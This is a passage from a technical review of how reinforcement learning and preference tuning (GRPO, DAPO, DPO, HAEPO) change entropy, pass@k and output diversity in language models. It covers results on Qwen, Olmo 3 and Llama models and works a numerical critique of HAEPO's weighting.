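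Whether an update lowers entropy depends on which answers it favours. In the three-answer example, entropy fell from 1.03 to 0.99 because the most likely answer gained the most probability. If C had been the only correct answer, a step of the same size would have raised entropy to 1.06. A pretrained model is usually right more often when it is confident, so updates that lower entropy outweigh those that raise it. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that training on correct samples sharpens the policy, while training on wrong ones promotes exploration. This fits the analysis of squeezing, in which lowering the probability of a likely answer spreads the distribution out and lowering that of an unlikely answer concentrates it.

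The oldest control is an entropy bonus, which adds the policy's token entropy, times a coefficient, to the objective. Another is to raise the upper limit of PPO's clipping band. With a band of 0.8 to 1.2, the objective gives no gradient for raising a token's probability from 0.01 past 0.012 in one round of updates, or from 0.5 past 0.6. A higher limit gives unlikely tokens more room to grow. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, uses this method, called Clip-Higher. Like all clipping, it has no effect when each batch is used for only one update. *PAEC* (2026) reviews these controls and also mentions methods that limit updates on the tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy.

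*DiPO* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares several controls on three Qwen models. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with eight samples per problem.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.9 | 53.2 | 42.1 |
| DAPO | 49.4 | 53.2 | 42.7 |
| DAPO with entropy bonus | 50.0 | 53.9 | 42.6 |
| DiPO | 50.6 | 54.8 | 43.6 |

The differences are small, and besides changing the clipping, DAPO discards groups in which the answers are all right or all wrong. DiPO keeps some of these groups. If all the answers are wrong and the policy was confident, it gives the least expected answer a reward of 1. If all are right and the policy was unsure, it gives the least expected answer a reward of 0. The table suggests that this can raise average accuracy, but penalizing unusual correct solutions may reduce useful variety.

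More entropy isn't always better. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) filtered updates by their effect on entropy while training a Qwen model on a question-answering task. Letting through more of the updates that raise entropy made the reward collapse after about 700 steps. Removing more of those that lower it brought the collapse forward to about 150 steps. (Collapse here meant that the reward more than halved within 50 steps and stayed low.)

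Using a single entropy target for all prompts may be a mistake. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that easy prompts benefit from a sharper policy, and that entropy needs to be preserved only on prompts at the edge of the model's ability.

### Do trained models fall behind their base models?

If training narrows the search, a base model should overtake its trained version when both get enough attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue and colleagues, reported this pattern and started a long dispute. Trained models scored higher on pass@1, but base models overtook them at large $k$, often by $k = 128$ or 1,024. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training mostly raises the probability of solutions the base model can already produce.

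*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a plausible reason: ordinary training gets no signal from problems beyond the model's ability. The paper argues that a curriculum can supply the missing structure. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) instead proposes that early training narrows the range of problems a model can solve and prolonged training expands it.

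The most careful test so far suggests that the pattern is real for some models but smaller and less general than early plots made it look. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) points out that pass@k estimates at different $k$ reuse the same samples, so separate error bars can't establish that two curves cross. Yang's test requires evidence of both a lead at small $k$ and a deficit at larger $k$. Of nine public models he tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer, only one passed, and only narrowly. None passed after he corrected for the number of comparisons.

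The token limit strongly affected the results because base models tend to write longer answers, and a checker counts an unfinished answer as wrong. On the same 1,000 problems, DeepScaleR-1.5B did not fall behind its base model at 8,000 tokens, fell behind at 16,000 but not by a statistically significant amount, and clearly fell behind at 32,000. Yang therefore used the highest limit for a new test on 1,060 competition problems. The table shows how many percentage points each trained model's pass@k was above or below its base model's.

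| Trained model | k = 1 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 |

The crossing was statistically supported only for the two smaller models. ProRL itself came from prolonged training, so longer training doesn't reliably undo the narrowing.

The small deficits at $k = 128$ are the net result of larger gains and losses. Each of the smaller models failed to solve 33 problems that the base model had solved at least once in 128 attempts, but solved 11 or 12 that the base model never had. Some of this is luck, since a problem with a true success rate of 1 in 128 has a 37 per cent chance of no success in 128 attempts. But luck can't explain the starkest case, in which the base model solved each of two problems 14 times out of 128, and ProRL, after training, solved one of them 105 times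 and the other never.

On the lost problems, one wrong answer accounted for 51 to 58 per cent of the trained models' attempts, compared with 32 per cent on similar problems they could still solve. When Yang gave ProRL the first 2,048 tokens of the base model's correct solutions to nine lost problems, it reached the right answer only 2.3 per cent of the time.

In a controlled experiment, Yang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with four versions of GRPO and tested each on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 attempts. All four fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts, and a tenfold weaker KL penalty made little difference. At 4,096 attempts they trailed by 10 to 17 problems, though none of these final gaps was statistically clear. A version trained by supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions stayed ahead of the base model and led it by 24 problems at 4,096 attempts. The comparison isn't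 quite even, because the reference solutions add information that GRPO training doesn't use. GRPO also reduced the number of different answers per problem from 18.2 to about 4, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 8.6.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attribute the collapse to continued training on problems that the model can already solve. If one of eight samples is correct and the true success rate is 1/8, at least one of 256 attempts is practically certain to succeed. More training on that problem can't improve its pass@256, but it still sharpens the policy and can reduce performance on other problems. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs, the last 15 raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. The trained model could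 solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved.

Chen and colleagues found that updating the model only on problems with no correct sample raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. To learn from these problems, they give each wrong answer a reward of −1 and do not subtract the group average. Their full method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, gives most weight to problems with few or no correct samples. It matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks, with some loss in pass@1. On MATH-500, for example, its pass@1 was 75.6 per cent, compared with 77.5 for GRPO.

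Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, also shift the emphasis towards hard problems. They point out that expected reward is just pass@1, whereas the logarithm of a problem's success probability $p$ takes every $k$ into account:

$$\nabla \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k} \nabla\, \text{pass@}k.$$

Maximising the logarithm of the success probability $p$ multiplies each problem's gradient by $1/p$, so a problem solved 1 per cent of the time gets a weight of 100 and one solved half the time a weight of 2. In practice, the method divides each advantage by the group's average reward. Tajwar and colleagues report that, with a perfect checker, the trained models needed up to 20 times fewer samples than GRPO-trained ones for the same result. The weighting resembles inverse probability scaling but works across problems. All correct answers to one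 problem still get the same advantage, so training still favours the more common ones.

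## How much variety is lost in practice, and how much of it was useful

Developers usually run supervised fine-tuning before DPO, so you can't tell from a finished model alone which stage reduced its variety. To find out, researchers need copies of the same model saved after each stage. The Allen Institute for AI publishes such copies of its Olmo 3 models, and Karouzos and colleagues measured 13 of them, all with 7 billion parameters. They found that supervised fine-tuning can remove far more variety than DPO, and that DPO's effect differs greatly between pipelines.

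### Losses at each stage of Olmo 3

The 13 models are the base model and its descendants along three lines of training:

- The Think models write out their reasoning before answering. Their supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples of reasoning generated by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 pairs followed, and then a variant of GRPO with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty.
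- The Instruct models answer directly. They went through the same three stages, but their 2.2 million supervised examples came from more sources, including several GPT models, and DPO used about 260,000 pairs.
- The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, most with 500 prompts each. They removed any written-out reasoning and compared the final answers, mainly by the average cosine distance between their embeddings. The table shows how much each stage changed that distance, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the tasks.

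| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

By the Vendi score, 16 samples from the base model contained the equivalent of about 3.4 distinct answers, compared with about 1.8 for the finished Think and Instruct models. These figures are averages, and results differed widely between tasks. In the Instruct line, DPO removed 63 per cent of the base model's distance on CRUXEval, where a model predicts what a program will output, and 53 per cent on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. It removed only 2 per cent on WildBench, a set of real user requests, and added 21 per cent on GSM8K.

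The 93 per cent for RL-Zero is less impressive than it looks, because most of these models also improved little. They solved between 50 and 61 per cent of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model, 80 for Instruct and 93 for Think. A judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. Only one learned to program well, solving 66.5 per cent of HumanEval's coding problems on the first attempt. Its correct programs were about as similar to each other as Think's when measured with a code embedding, although their structure varied nearly as much as that of the base model's programs.

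### Training data, method and starting point

Think and Instruct used the same methods in the same order but lost their variety at different stages, so the method alone can't explain where the loss occurs. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Two teacher models write in a limited range of ways, so a model that imitates them well does too. Broader data leaves more variety after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO can then remove that variety.

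They also made the Think models skip their reasoning, to test whether reasoning before answering was responsible for the loss of diversity. On most tasks this changed little. For GSM8K, the distance was 0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without. Their figures show that diversity did recover for summaries of Reddit posts, although they report that it did not recover on any task. The distance rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got much worse, and the share that a judge preferred to a reference summary fell from 38.2 to 12.5 per cent.

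The design can't fully separate the effect of the data from that of the starting point, because Instruct's supervised fine-tuning started from the Think model after its own supervised fine-tuning. The −38 in the table compares the result with the base model, but the stage itself increased diversity. The first round of supervised fine-tuning cut diversity from 100 to 38, the second raised it to 62, and DPO lowered it to 39. The second round's broader data may explain the recovery, but Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that retraining a collapsed model may also explain it. The preference pairs also differed between the two lines. A cleaner experiment would train both lines from the base model and use the same preference pairs for both.

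DPO removed 37 per cent of the diversity that Instruct still had before DPO, and about 11 per cent of what Think still had. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO's updates are small in a collapsed model because the chosen and rejected responses have similar implied rewards. This can't be the whole explanation, because every pair has the same weight at the start of DPO, however varied the model is.

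An earlier experiment by the same group varied the method but kept more of the setup fixed. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts and measured the embedding distance between its summaries of news articles. Each row shows a different way of adapting the model to news.

| Adaptation to news | Supervised only | DPO | GRPO | PPO |
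|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on news | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on both | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Model-written labels | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

With Reddit data alone, DPO nearly halved diversity, and PPO reduced it slightly more. With supervised fine-tuning on news, DPO did not change it. The supervised model's diversity ranged from 0.07 to 0.46 depending on the data, a larger range than any preference method produced in a single row. These results cover one model and one task, but they agree with the Olmo 3 results that DPO's effect depends on the rest of the training recipe.

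DPO contributes to the loss of diversity in other models too. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) followed OLMo-2-7B, from the previous generation, through the same three stages. Average diversity fell at every stage on two sets of prompts, and all three preregistered comparisons were statistically significant.

Some of the evidence that preference training reduces variety comes from older work that did not test DPO. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared supervised fine-tuning with RLHF, using PPO on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs. The RLHF summaries were better but varied much less in wording and meaning. They contradicted each other about as often as the supervised model's did. In a preliminary test of instruction following, the researchers found no meaningful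 difference in diversity, perhaps because their measures suited short texts. Their comparison started with the supervised model, so it couldn't show how much variety supervised fine-tuning had already removed.

Kirk and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty, and diversity fell further. Under the formula for the optimal policy, a stronger penalty should have kept the policy closer to the supervised model, which was more varied, so diversity should have fallen less. The optimum alone therefore can't explain these results.

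The claim that DPO collapses diversity is therefore too general. DPO can remove a lot of variety when the model still has it, as happened in the Instruct line. But it accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variety Think lost before reinforcement learning, and about a third of Instruct's total loss. Replacing DPO with a gentler method would have preserved little more variety in Think, because most of it was gone before DPO began.

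### Lost errors and lost correct answers

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable answers to separate the removal of errors from the loss of variety among correct answers. The table makes the same separation, using their published distances for the base model and the finished Instruct model. Its last column gives the fall in distance among correct answers as a share of the fall among all answers.

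| Task | All answers | Correct answers | Genuine narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval (programs) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

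The paper's text gives roughly similar figures for IFEval (83.4 per cent), mathematics (57 to 64 per cent) and HumanEval (less than 10 per cent). For MBPP, it reports that 38 per cent was genuine, but in the distances above, 38 per cent is the share due to removing errors, so the two shares may have been swapped.

The second column includes only problems that the model solved at least twice, so the base model's figure comes from fewer and probably easier problems than the trained model's. This bias matters most on HumanEval, where the base model rarely succeeded.

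A single training stage can reduce variety without improving answers. When DPO followed supervised fine-tuning in the Instruct line, the distance among correct geometry answers fell from 0.140 to 0.082, while accuracy fell from 26.5 to 23.0 per cent and pass@16 from 61.0 to 54.9. Algebra showed the same pattern. Removing errors alone can't explain these losses. Reinforcement learning later raised geometry accuracy to 42.6 per cent and pass@16 to 63.3.

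DPO's effect was much more favourable on news summaries. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the distance fell from 0.223 to 0.075, but the share of summaries that the judge preferred to the reference rose from 20.0 to 95.4 per cent. Much of the variety before DPO probably came from bad summaries. On Reddit posts, DPO cut the distance by a quarter, and the preferred share fell from 72.2 to 70.4 per cent.

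Variety among correct answers also affects how much a model gains from repeated sampling. RL-Zero-Math and the Think model without its reasoning both solved about 49 per cent of the algebra problems on the first attempt. RL-Zero-Math's correct answers were twice as far apart, and majority voting over 16 samples raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the other model. But a model that gains more from voting can still be less accurate. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points to 80.4 per cent, while Think gained almost nothing and scored 93.4.

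### Stories and contested questions

Stories have no correct answer to converge on, so a loss of variety is harder to justify. For prompts from WritingPrompts, a collection of story ideas, the base model's 16 stories contained 6.9 effectively different ones by the Vendi score, while each finished model's contained 2.6. But the wording became more varied, so a user who asked for several stories would get much the same kind of story in different sentences. In the Think line, the corrected n-gram measure rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

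The judge nevertheless preferred each finished model's stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. It compared single stories, so it couldn't penalise a model for producing similar ones. Most of the loss of variety came from supervised fine-tuning, and DPO removed only 6 per cent of the base model's distance in Think and 9 per cent in Instruct.

Karouzos and colleagues are most concerned about value-laden questions. On PRISM, which contains people's conversations with language models about values and controversial subjects, both finished models lost 78 per cent of the base model's embedding distance, mostly from supervised fine-tuning. On TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, Think lost 79 per cent and Instruct 67 per cent. Nearly all of Instruct's loss there came from DPO and reinforcement learning.

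These losses are large, but Think lost just as much variety on one-sentence news summaries (80 per cent), so value-laden questions aren't a special case. The consequences may still be worse for them. On TruthfulQA, the models lost variety without becoming more accurate. The base model gave at least one correct answer in 16 attempts on 28.5 per cent of the questions, while the finished models did so on fewer than 20 per cent.

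Embedding distance can't show which opinions have disappeared. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* tested for this directly, using questions about everyday decisions that have two reasonable answers, such as one that favours individual choice and one that favours the group. The researchers trained models to prefer one side, then asked them new questions. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF all made the trained side dominant, including on topics absent from training. With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose that side almost every time after training on a small fraction of the data.

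The models also became worse at giving the other side's answer when a prompt asked for it. The main problem was that they could no longer tell which answer expressed the requested view. After a little extra training on recognizing this, Llama-3.1 went from almost never following such requests to following them on over 90 per cent of new questions, while largely keeping its trained preference. It had therefore not lost the ability to express the other view. However, the recognition prompts closely resembled the requests, so some of the recovery may be due to the similar wording. The training data was also deliberately one-sided, so the experiment shows what can happen but is a poor estimate of how much variety ordinary pipelines lose.

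### Counting only good answers

Shypula and colleagues measured useful variety on 108 open-ended programming tasks and 100 story prompts. They tested Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models and versions of them trained by supervised fine-tuning, DPO or reinforcement learning. The table compares each kind of preference-tuned model with supervised models from the same family. Differences are measured in standard deviations, and positive values mean that the preference-tuned models were more varied. A model trained with both DPO and reinforcement learning is listed under reinforcement learning.

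| Comparison with supervised fine-tuning | Ignoring quality | Adjusted for quality |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, programs | −1.52 | +0.39 |
| Reinforcement learning, programs | −2.29 | +2.49 |
| DPO, stories | −1.61 | +0.96 |
| Reinforcement learning, stories | −4.67 | +2.76 |

All the differences are statistically significant except DPO's quality-adjusted gain on programs. The sign changes because preference tuning produced many more usable answers. The working programs from preference-tuned models were more repetitive than those from supervised models, but there were so many more of them that their total variety was higher. This agrees with the Olmo 3 results, where training both removed errors and reduced the variety of correct answers.

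For stories, the adjusted score depends heavily on how it combines quality with difference. With quality and similarity both rated from 0 to 1, a pair's score is

$$V(g)\, V(g')\, \big(1 - \mathrm{Sim}(g, g')\big),$$

where $V$ is the quality of a story. Two mediocre stories with quality 0.5 and similarity 0.2 score 0.20. Two good stories with quality 0.9 and similarity 0.6 score 0.32, although they are much more alike. A model can thus gain "diversity" by writing better stories with less variety. That is a reasonable score for someone who wants one good story and a little choice, but not for someone collecting different plots.

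These results weaken the claim that DPO makes models less useful for varied work. A user who draws the same number of samples from each model may well get more good options from DPO than from supervised fine-tuning. But the results don't show that DPO preserves the good options a model could produce before DPO.

### Moving diversity towards a target

Lost variety can also be recovered. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares models with the people they were supposed to imitate. It uses collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question are identical. If people's answers split 50, 30 and 20 per cent, their collision probability is $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38$. If a model's answers split 80, 15 and 5 per cent, its collision probability is 0.665, which is 1.75 times the human value. A ratio of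 1 means equal diversity, and a higher ratio means the model is too uniform.

They tested four small Gemma and Qwen chat models on three large opinion surveys, giving the models a demographic description and a question. Before further training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. After supervised fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 real responses, all four were within 10 per cent of the human level on every survey. Fine-tuning on too little data could make the ratio worse. One Qwen model's ratio started close to 1 and rose to 2.22 on one survey before it recovered.

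On programming problems, the Qwen models' programs varied more in structure than people's accepted solutions did, and the Gemma models' programs varied less. Fine-tuning on the human solutions moved all four models closer to the human level of variety.

Skobelev and colleagues prove a bound that explains why this should happen. If $p$ is the distribution of human answers and $q$ the model's, their collision probabilities can differ by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$. A divergence of 0.01 therefore guarantees a gap of at most 0.1. A small gap doesn't guarantee a small divergence, because a model that assigns 20, 30 and 50 per cent to the three answers above has the same collision probability as people but the wrong distribution of answers.

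The bound also helps explain the Olmo 3 results. Supervised fine-tuning moves a model's diversity towards that of its data, and the data for Think came from only two models, so more examples from those two models would not have restored the lost variety. With DPO, the objective also limits variety. More votes give a more precise estimate of what people prefer, but with a small $\beta$ the optimal policy still exaggerates the majority's preference.

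## History aggregation in HAEPO: the objective, the argument and the experiments

History-Aggregated Exploratory Policy Optimization (HAEPO) tries to preserve exploration by changing how much each sampled response counts in the loss. Trivedi and colleagues proposed it in August 2025 as a general method for reinforcement learning, and tested it on small decision and control problems as well as on language models. For long responses, the formula seems to discourage exploration instead. It gives most of the weight to the responses that were already most probable, so a good but unlikely response hardly affects training. The experiments don't show whether HAEPO preserves diversity in language models, because the one that used them did not measure it.

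### Three kinds of history

In HAEPO, the history is the sequence of choices within one trajectory. For a language model these choices are tokens, and HAEPO sums their log-probabilities into a single number, the sequence log-likelihood. This sum doesn't show where in the response the unlikely tokens were. A response that opens with a surprising idea and continues predictably can have the same log-likelihood as one that is predictable until the end.

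Other methods keep a record from earlier in training, which may be a count of how often each answer to a problem has appeared, as in Song and colleagues' exploration bonuses, or the length of the shortest correct solution so far. A method needs some such record to tell whether an answer is new. HAEPO has none, so it can't directly reward historical exploration. Its loss would not reflect the repetition if the policy gave the same answer in every batch for a thousand updates.

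A training method can also compare the current policy with an earlier version, as PPO's clipping and the usual KL penalty do. HAEPO uses a frozen copy of the previous policy for this comparison.

### Building the loss

Take a batch of $M$ trajectories, and let $R_k$ be the return of trajectory $k$, which is its total reward. (In control problems, later rewards count slightly less.) Trivedi and colleagues build the loss in five steps:

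1. Compute the sequence log-likelihood of each trajectory, $L_k$.
2. Turn the log-likelihoods into weights that sum to one:
$$w_k = \frac{\exp(L_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \exp(L_j)}.$$
3. Multiply each return by its weight and add up the results. Training tries to make this sum, $\sum_k w_k R_k$, as large as possible.
4. Add a bonus for the entropy of the weights, $H(w) = -\sum_k w_k \log w_k$.
5. Subtract a penalty for the KL divergence between these weights and the weights $w^{\mathrm{ref}}$ that the reference policy would give the same trajectories.

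Written as a loss to minimise, the whole objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k} w_k R_k \;-\; \beta_{\mathrm{ent}}\, H(w) \;+\; \beta_{\mathrm{kl}}\, \mathrm{KL}(w \,\|\, w^{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Trivedi and colleagues justify the first two steps in terms of credit assignment, the problem of working out which choices led to a reward. They argue that methods which treat each step of a trajectory separately dilute the signal when the trajectory is long and give noisy updates, and that a single weight per trajectory would avoid this dilution. They take the weights from the Plackett–Luce model of rankings, in which someone picks items one after another, each time with probability proportional to the item's strength. The weight $w_k$ is the probability that trajectory $k$ is picked first when each trajectory's strength is its probability under the policy.

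The entropy bonus is meant to keep the weights spread over many trajectories, which should preserve variety in whole responses. The usual entropy bonus acts on individual tokens instead. The KL penalty is meant to keep each update small.

The credit-assignment argument is weaker for language models than it sounds. When the reward comes only at the end of a response, an ordinary policy gradient multiplies the gradient of the whole sequence log-likelihood by one advantage. HAEPO also gives every token in a response the same multiplier, so it is no better at identifying which tokens mattered. The new part is the softmax across trajectories. The abstract describes its weights as proportional to the returns, but the formula for $w_k$ contains only log-likelihoods.

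### Which responses the loss reinforces

The appendix to the HAEPO paper derives the gradient. One can rearrange it to show how strongly a small update pushes each trajectory's log-likelihood up or down:

$$\text{push}_k = w_k \Big[ (R_k - \bar{R}) \;-\; \beta_{\mathrm{ent}}\big(\log w_k + H(w)\big) \;-\; \beta_{\mathrm{kl}}\big(D_k - \bar{D}\big) \Big].$$

Here $\bar{R} = \sum_j w_j R_j$ is the weighted average return, $D_k = \log w_k - \log w_k^{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\bar{D}$ is its weighted average. The weight $w_k$ multiplies everything inside the brackets, including the entropy term.

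The paper doesn't work through a numerical example, so the one below is this report's own, using only the formulas Trivedi and colleagues published. Suppose a policy writes three responses to a prompt, one poor, one fair and one good, and the good one is the least likely. The table leaves out the entropy and KL terms for now. Its last row shows an ordinary policy gradient with the mean reward of the three responses as its baseline.

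| | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | −30 | −33 | −39 |
| Reward | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| HAEPO weight | 0.952 | 0.047 | 0.0001 |
| HAEPO push | −0.0136 | +0.0135 | +0.0001 |
| Policy-gradient push | −0.122 | −0.022 | +0.144 |

Under HAEPO, the good response gets about 1/150 of the upward push that the fair one gets. The policy gradient instead pushes the good response up most and the fair one slightly down. A higher learning rate could make HAEPO's pushes larger but wouldn't change their proportions.

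The difference matters most for exploration, because exploration is supposed to find unlikely responses with high rewards. The policy found one here, but HAEPO learns very little from it.

Long responses make this worse. Differences in log-likelihood tend to grow with length, and the softmax turns a difference of 10 between two responses into a ratio of about 22,000 between their weights. Length also affects the weights directly. If every token has probability 0.9, a 100-token response gets about 38,000 times the weight of a 200-token one. In a batch with several short responses and one long one, the short ones usually receive nearly all of the learning signal, regardless of the long one's quality.

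If one response has almost all the weight, the policy learns very little from the batch. The weighted average return $\bar{R}$ is then almost equal to that response's own return, so that response contributes almost nothing to the update. The other responses also contribute little, because they have almost no weight.

### Why the extra terms barely help

In the example, the entropy term acts in the right direction, pushing the poor response down and the other two up. But the good response's tiny weight multiplies this term too. With the coefficient of 0.01 that Trivedi and colleagues used for language models, the entropy term increases the push on the good response by about 11 per cent and on the fair one by about 10 per cent. The push on the fair response is still about 145 times as large as the push on the good one, and a coefficient of 0.1 only reduces this ratio to about 138.

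Rescaling the rewards doesn't solve the problem either. Trivedi and colleagues suggest dividing each return by the sum of the returns, or subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean has no effect on the gradient, because the weights sum to one. Dividing by the sum or the standard deviation changes the reward's strength relative to the entropy and KL terms, but not the proportions between the reward pushes.

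More seriously, $H(w)$ is the entropy of the weights in a batch, not the entropy of the policy. Suppose the policy has collapsed and produces the same response eight times. All eight copies have the same log-likelihood, so each has a weight of 1/8, and $H(w)$ reaches its maximum, log 8 ≈ 2.08. The weights of the three different responses in the table have an entropy of only 0.19, out of a possible 1.10. The bonus can therefore be largest when the policy gives only one answer, so it can't detect diversity collapse.

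The KL term has a similar limitation. If an update lowers the log-likelihoods of all three responses by 10, the weights don't change and the penalty stays at zero, even though probability has moved to responses outside the batch. The DPO loss has the same limitation. When the current policy still equals the reference, the KL term also contributes nothing to the gradient.

The objective's optimum is a separate matter. If training could set the three weights freely, the combination of return, entropy and KL would be highest at

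$$w_k \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{R_k + \beta_{\mathrm{kl}} \log w_k^{\mathrm{ref}}}{\beta_{\mathrm{ent}} + \beta_{\mathrm{kl}}}\right).$$

With both coefficients at 0.01 and the starting policy as the reference, this would make the good response billions of times as likely as the fair one. So the loss favors the good response, but its gradient barely raises that response's probability. Training would have moved on to other batches before the response became likely enough to matter.

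The gradient printed in the paper's main text also contains a slip. The entropy term sums to zero, which would mean that the bonus has no effect. The appendix has the correct form. The slip probably didn't affect the experiments, because software normally derives the gradient from the loss. Trivedi and colleagues also found that their code's gradients closely matched numerical estimates.

### Counting probability twice

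An ordinary policy gradient already favours likely answers, because it samples them more often. HAEPO then gives each sampled copy a weight that also depends on its probability. In a large batch, answer $i$ appears in proportion to its probability $\pi_i$, and the weight of each copy is proportional to $\pi_i$ too. The total weight of the answer is therefore

$$q_i = \frac{\pi_i^2}{\sum_j \pi_j^2}.$$

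In the earlier example with correct answers A and B (probabilities 0.5 and 0.3) and a wrong answer C (0.2), one policy gradient step raised A's score 1.67 times as much as B's. HAEPO's reward term raises A's score by 0.069 and B's by 0.025, a ratio of 2.78, or 1.67 squared. For the same reduction in C's score, HAEPO widens the gap between A and B nearly twice as much as the policy gradient does.

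The entropy term has more effect here because the three probabilities are not far apart. A coefficient of 0.01 slows the drift between A and B by about 5 per cent, and 0.1 slows it by about half. A large enough coefficient would stop the drift, but it would have to be much larger for long responses with very different log-likelihoods.

The objective behaves better when all the trajectories in a batch have the same log-likelihood. Their weights are then equal, and HAEPO makes the same update as a policy gradient with the batch mean as its baseline. This is true of the first update, for example, if each trajectory is a single choice and the policy initially gives every option the same probability.

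Probability also counts only once if the responses come from a fixed list that doesn't depend on the policy. In that case $\sum_k w_k R_k$ is exactly the policy's expected reward, given that its answer is on the list. A developer with four stored answers per prompt could therefore use the loss without squaring the probabilities. An unlikely answer would still get a small push at first, as it does under the exact gradient of the expected reward.

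### An older form of the same loss

The part of HAEPO's loss that contains the returns is almost ten years older than HAEPO. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, sampled several translations of a sentence, weighted each by its share of their total probability, and minimised the weighted average error. They added an exponent $\alpha$ to control how uneven the weights are:

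$$w_k = \frac{\pi(y_k \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_j \pi(y_j \mid x)^{\alpha}}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, these weights are HAEPO's. Shen and colleagues found that translation quality depended critically on $\alpha$. In their Chinese–English test, setting it to 0.1 made the translations dramatically worse, 0.005 made them much better, and 0.0001 scored lower than 0.005. With 0.005, the method improved on ordinary supervised training by up to 7.2 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations.

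The three-response example suggests why a small exponent helps. With $\alpha = 0.005$ the weights are 0.340, 0.335 and 0.325, so the update pushes the poor and fair responses down and the good one up, in nearly the same proportions as the policy gradient does. HAEPO's implicit exponent of 1 is 200 times the value that worked in translation. But the translation result may not transfer directly to HAEPO, because Shen and colleagues always included the human translation among the candidates, and it may have been much less likely than the model's own samples.

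They also removed duplicate translations before computing the weights. This reduces the double counting, because an answer that appears five times in the batch then counts once. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that keeping duplicates gives likely outputs more relative weight and may slow learning. HAEPO's published formula doesn't include this step, though removing duplicates would make little difference for long responses, since two samples are seldom identical.

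Choshen and colleagues also prove that this kind of training does not maximise the expected reward, and may settle on a policy that isn't even a local maximum. The weights make each sampled response compete only with the others in the batch, whereas a policy gradient can take probability from any response. The gradient also doesn't account for how changing the policy changes which responses it will sample.

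Trivedi and colleagues claim that HAEPO's gradient is unbiased. Their proof is for an estimator with an extra term for the change in the sampling distribution, but their final gradient formula omits that term. Even with the term, the estimator would be unbiased for the gradient of HAEPO's own objective, which is not the expected reward.

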